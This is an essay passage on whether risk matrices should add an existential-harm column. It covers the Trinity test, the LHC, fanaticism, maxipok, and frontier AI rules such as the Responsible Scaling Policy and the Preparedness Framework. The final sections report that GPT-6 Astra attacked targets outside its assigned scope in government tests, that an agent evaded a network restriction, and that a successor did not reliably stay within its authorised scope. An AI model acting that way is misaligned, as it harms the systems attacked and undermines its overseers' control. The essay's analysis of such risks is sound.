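| Tonn | To check a hazard against 10⁻²⁰ | High down to 10⁻²⁰ and acceptable below it |

The largest difference is that an official may accept a High risk, whereas Taleb and colleagues forbid any risk of ruin and would have engineers change the project until ruin is no longer possible. Treating ruin as infinite harm also brings back range compression in an extreme form, because a one in ten chance of extinction and a one in a trillion chance then have the same expected harm. An official with money to fix only one would have no reason to choose the first, but someone who follows maxipok would choose it.

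### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, exploded its first device in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Three years earlier the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that such an explosion could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy from fusion would heat the air nearby, and if the heating outpaced the cooling, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone.

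Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated that at every temperature the hot gas would lose more energy as radiation than the fusion reactions could produce, so the reaction would die out. But they called further work on the subject "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) quotes this reservation as evidence that the people in charge went ahead without being sure. However, the report dates from 1946, a year after the test, so it records what the three thought afterwards. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, had worked through the problem in 1942 and considered it settled.

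The best-known number comes from Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him and reported in a 1959 article that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly below that. Bethe denied in 1976 that anyone had found such a probability, because the physicists had concluded that ignition was impossible. In his 1956 memoir, Compton gave no such threshold and wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind.

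Three in a million may therefore never have been a real estimate or limit, but it makes a good test of the matrix. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The table compares ignition with the death of one technician, using illustrative probabilities.

| Hazard | Probability | Code | Rating now | Rating with the new column | Expected deaths |
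|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | 3 in a million | 1D | Serious | High | About 7,000 |
| Death of one technician | 3 in a million | 1D | Serious | Serious | 0.000003 |
| Death of one technician | 1 in 500 | 1C | High | High | 0.002 |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | 1 in 2 million | 1E | Medium | High | About 1,150 |

At Compton's figure, the matrix gives the end of the world the same code as the equally likely death of one technician. With the Existential column, ignition is rated High at both probabilities shown.

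The column would not have stopped the test, since a High risk can still be accepted. It would have required the question to go to the most senior officials, but it had already reached them. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, went to see Compton about it in 1942. The decision changed because of an argument from physics that the event could not happen, which in the department's terms would move the hazard to Eliminated.

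The column also would not have settled who was entitled to accept the risk. At Trinity, a user representative would have had to speak for everyone on Earth. Häggström considers whether such a decision needs informed consent, as surgery does. No large project could go ahead if every person had a veto, but he notes that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would not count anything less as informed consent. Häggström settles for democratic consent by a well-informed electorate, which a secret wartime project could not have sought.

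### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined how far anyone should trust an argument that a disaster is nearly impossible. They were writing when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

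P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report normally contains only P(X given A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose physicists calculate this as 10⁻¹². If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does, the risk from a mistake is 10⁻⁷, or 100,000 times the calculated figure. Almost all of the risk therefore comes from the possibility of a mistake. With 8 billion people alive, a 10⁻⁷ chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 expected deaths.

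Good physicists make such mistakes. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb assumed that one form of the bomb's lithium, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It contributed so much that the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

So a hazard in the Existential column should not move to Eliminated because of one calculation. A separate argument that shares no assumptions with that calculation is worth more than making the calculation more precise. For the collider, physicists could point out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. Taleb and colleagues accept this kind of evidence when they say that some risks are practically zero because the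 Earth has survived so many natural variations.

Taleb and colleagues argue that unreliable estimates justify a stricter rule when one of the outcomes is ruin, even if the evidence for danger is as poor as the evidence for safety, because more doubt makes the chance of ruin larger. If the best estimate is 1 in 10 billion but there is a 1% chance that the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the average is about one in a million. This holds as long as the harm is all on one side of the decision. Engineers must still judge, without a rule to settle it, whether a path to the outcome exists and whether people could recover from it.

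### Tiny probabilities that dominate every choice

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if even the tiniest chance of a large enough outcome outweighs a modest but certain benefit. Häggström gives the example of crossing a street, which might start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He puts that chance above 10⁻³⁰. On some of Bostrom's estimates of how many people could ever live, which include settlers in other galaxies, even a chance of 10⁻³⁰ amounts to trillions of expected deaths, so nobody could live by such calculations.

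If a new AI model had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 8,000 people, which Häggström thinks deserves very serious weight. But he declines to call releasing it wrong on that calculation alone, because decision theorists have not agreed on how to treat tiny chances of enormous outcomes. He has also come to think of future generations as an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI, since everyone now alive is at risk.

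The obvious remedy, ignoring probabilities below some cut-off, can let a large risk pass unnoticed when it is divided into small ones. Hegna made this complaint about separate hazards under the department's standard. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that the difficulty is general, since any theory must recklessly favor tiny chances of huge gains, timidly pass up enormous gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, or rank options inconsistently.

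The objection is strong against maxipok combined with huge future populations, and even stronger against infinite harm. It is weaker against the Existential column, because engineers who use the column do not multiply probability by severity. A High rating requires a program to look for safeguards and obtain a senior signature, but not to spend without limit. The column avoids fanaticism about money only by inviting a different kind of excess.

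### Every project rated High

An engineer could trace a path to extinction from almost any hazard. For example, the fuel line that drips onto a hot engine could bring down an aircraft near a tense border, a government could mistake the crash for an attack, and a nuclear war could follow. If every such story put a hazard in the Existential column, every aircraft program would have dozens of High risks. Senior officials would sign them in batches and overlook the one that deserved attention, much as they now overlook it among the hazards coded 1E.

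The column also fails Cox's test of weak consistency, which the department's matrix passes. If each life is valued at $10 million, an extinction hazard with a probability below about 1 in 80 trillion has an expected loss under $1,000. It is still rated High, while some hazards with an expected loss close to that are rated Low. Anyone who measures risk by expected loss will consider this a clear mistake.

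Taleb and colleagues answer the objection by limiting their rule to harm that spreads everywhere and never ends, which most of what an army buys could not cause, whatever went wrong with it. The same idea would work as a credibility test. A hazard would enter the column only if engineers could write down each step from the first failure to the irrecoverable outcome, with a known mechanism at every step. Ignition of the atmosphere would have passed in 1942, because physicists knew that nitrogen nuclei could fuse. An accidental launch of a nuclear missile would also pass. The leaking fuel line would not, because it could lead to an irrecoverable outcome only if several governments each made a terrible decision that the leak had hardly caused.

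The department used such a test in its 1993 revision, which had engineers assess the "worst credible mishap". But calling an outcome "credible" is a judgement about its probability. Someone who thinks an outcome very unlikely will tend to call it not credible, so a low probability will still excuse the hazard. The test also works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and it suits sudden accidents better than a slow loss of human control.

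### Existential risk on both sides

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, the Manhattan Project's scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first, so abandoning their own bomb also looked dangerous.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, a paper on decisions where nobody knows the probabilities, names three circumstances in which removing the worst case is a serious mistake: when doing so imposes high risks and costs, gives up large benefits or possible "miracles", or creates new uncertain risks. The paper mentions AI as a field where the question of removing the worst case may arise. Some people expect AI to prevent other disasters. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses,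 would accept up to a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction, partly because humanity faces many other threats and AI might help. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter".

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system to detect engineered pandemics has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe but would cut the chance of one from other causes from 0.5% to 0.2%. Building it would lower the total chance from 0.5% to 0.3%. An engineer filling in the department's matrix would record only the 0.1% and rate the system High, because the matrix has no place for risks that a project removes. Adding a column for existential outcomes would make that omission more serious.

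Maxipok deals with this case correctly because people who follow it compare totals, but they then need estimates for both sides, which a severity-dominant rule was meant to avoid. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) add in *Against Maxipok* that comparing totals can still go wrong. They argue that maxipok depends on the assumption that possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless, so that little matters except avoiding the second group. In an example Forethought published with the essay, a strong world government would cut extinction risk from 1% to 0% but lock in authoritarian control, lowering the value of all future civilisation by 5%. If the best future is worth 100, refusing the government gives 99 in expectation and accepting it gives 95, but a person who looks only at existential risk would accept it.

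The result depends on the risk being as low as 1%. At a 10% risk it reverses, with the world government worth 95 and the status quo 90. The example still shows that severity can't have absolute priority, even among very bad outcomes, but it does not show that ordinary harm should often outweigh an existential hazard. For most defence programs, a world government isn't an option, and maxipok and common sense will lead to the same choice.

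### Comparing the repairs

The objections suggest several changes to the all-High column, and each solves a different problem.

| Repair | What it solves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility test for entering the column | Far-fetched stories and too many High ratings | Unknown paths and slow changes |
| Cut-off below which a hazard leaves the column | Fanaticism | Many small risks that add up |
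| Ceiling above which no official may accept a hazard | Acceptance of a large risk by one person | The need for an estimate |
| Shared limit for all projects together | Small risks that add up | Who divides the allowance |
| Entry for existential risks that a project removes | Risk on both sides | Optimistic claims by the project's supporters |

A probability ceiling is the only repair that would ever produce a refusal. The ceilings proposed by Tonn (10⁻²⁰) and Aaronson (2%) differ by more than 18 orders of magnitude. Häggström declines to name a figure, but says his ceiling is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the risk he sees in current AI development, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

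He also warns against applying a ceiling to each project separately. If a 2% chance of extinction were acceptable for one AI model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and after 35 such releases extinction would be more likely than not. The ceiling therefore has to cover all projects together. Nobody has the authority to set such a ceiling for every government and company, and a department could set one only for its own systems.

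It is hard to see how anyone could show that a novel hazard has a probability much below one in a million, because any safety argument may contain a mistake. This also limits how low a useful ceiling can go. A one-in-a-million ceiling still permits 8,000 expected deaths, but a stricter one, such as Tonn's, amounts to a ban because no applicant could demonstrate compliance. The credibility test and the ceiling work best together. The test excludes the fuel lines, and the ceiling stops an official from approving a risk like Aaronson's 2%. For risks between the two, a rule can at most demand better arguments, independent safeguards and a decision by someone accountable.

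### Capability thresholds for frontier AI

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have adopted rules of this general kind without a risk matrix. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares these rules with practice in older industries. Nuclear regulators in the United Kingdom treat a risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. When a system reaches a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards.

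A capability threshold concerns what a model could help bring about and mostly leaves out how likely that is. If one copy of a model that can give expert help with a pathogen is open to the public and another is open only to ten vetted laboratories, the chance of misuse differs hugely, but both copies cross the same threshold. The company's obligation does not fall with the probability, so the threshold works as a severity-dominant rule. Ziosi and colleagues count this as a defect because thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect circumstances such as who the attackers are, which makes it harder to justify any particular safeguard or decide how strong it should be.

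The choice is still reasonable because a company can test a model's abilities before release, but has no historical record from which to estimate the probability of loss of control. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, in terms of likelihood and severity, and use that to set capability thresholds. They suggest that companies then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions, since risk estimates are not yet dependable enough.

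Other proposals specify which risks should count as intolerable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds, which comes close to a ceiling. Raman and colleagues (2025), whom Ziosi and colleagues cite, recommend intolerable-risk thresholds that extend to deception, discrimination and economic disruption. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin, to allow for tests that miss an ability and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often lack one.

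Companies consider probability again when they decide whether their safeguards are good enough, and Ziosi and colleagues describe several ways in which severity can then count for less. One is to judge a new model only by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a rival's. If 20 releases in a row each add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, each increase looks small, but the total risk rises by two points. Another is to accept one risk because the company has reduced risk elsewhere by an equal or greater amount. A developer could then claim that preventing 10,000 road deaths makes up for a one in a million chance of extinction, with its 8,000 expected deaths. An Existential column would rule out this exchange. Ziosi and colleagues report that it remains unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model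 unacceptable, a question that severity-dominant rules are meant to settle.

### Two tests in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had one of the strictest rules in the industry, a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

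Neither the severity of the harm nor its probability had changed. The new condition concerns what rivals are doing, and it applies the argument from risk on both sides to commercial competition. If others will build the same thing with less care, a pause by one careful company may not lower the total risk and could raise it. The argument may be correct, but every leading developer can make it, and if all of them do, none will pause and the pledge will protect nobody. The condition is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which had no exception for competitors.

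Anthropic has since moved partway back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to call for the whole industry to coordinate on the pace of development, and the company committed to admitting outside evaluators. There are no reports that it has restored the old pledge.

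OpenAI provides the other test. Its rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability levels, High and Critical. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reached Critical until it had specified safeguards to match. In early August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model, at first to a limited set of organisations.

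The top rating determined how OpenAI released the model but did not prevent the release, just as a High rating does not stop a defence program. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers has the full capability. The release therefore depended on a judgement that these controls made serious misuse unlikely enough, and OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, made that judgement itself. In the Department of Defense, the official who accepts the risk at least sits above the program.

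At the end of September, it became clearer how much depends on the controls. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assigned scope, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The attacks were simulated, and a test without filters doesn't measure the risk when they are on, but it does show what they have to prevent. An aviation regulator would want to know whether a failure of the filters alone could cause the disaster.

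The Critical level in cybersecurity has a threshold far below extinction and is not an Existential category, but the case still helps show how such a rule works under commercial pressure. After an agent in a training run evaded a network restriction on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 29 September, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

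OpenAI's Critical rating led to a restricted release, while its training pause in September followed an incident that had already happened.
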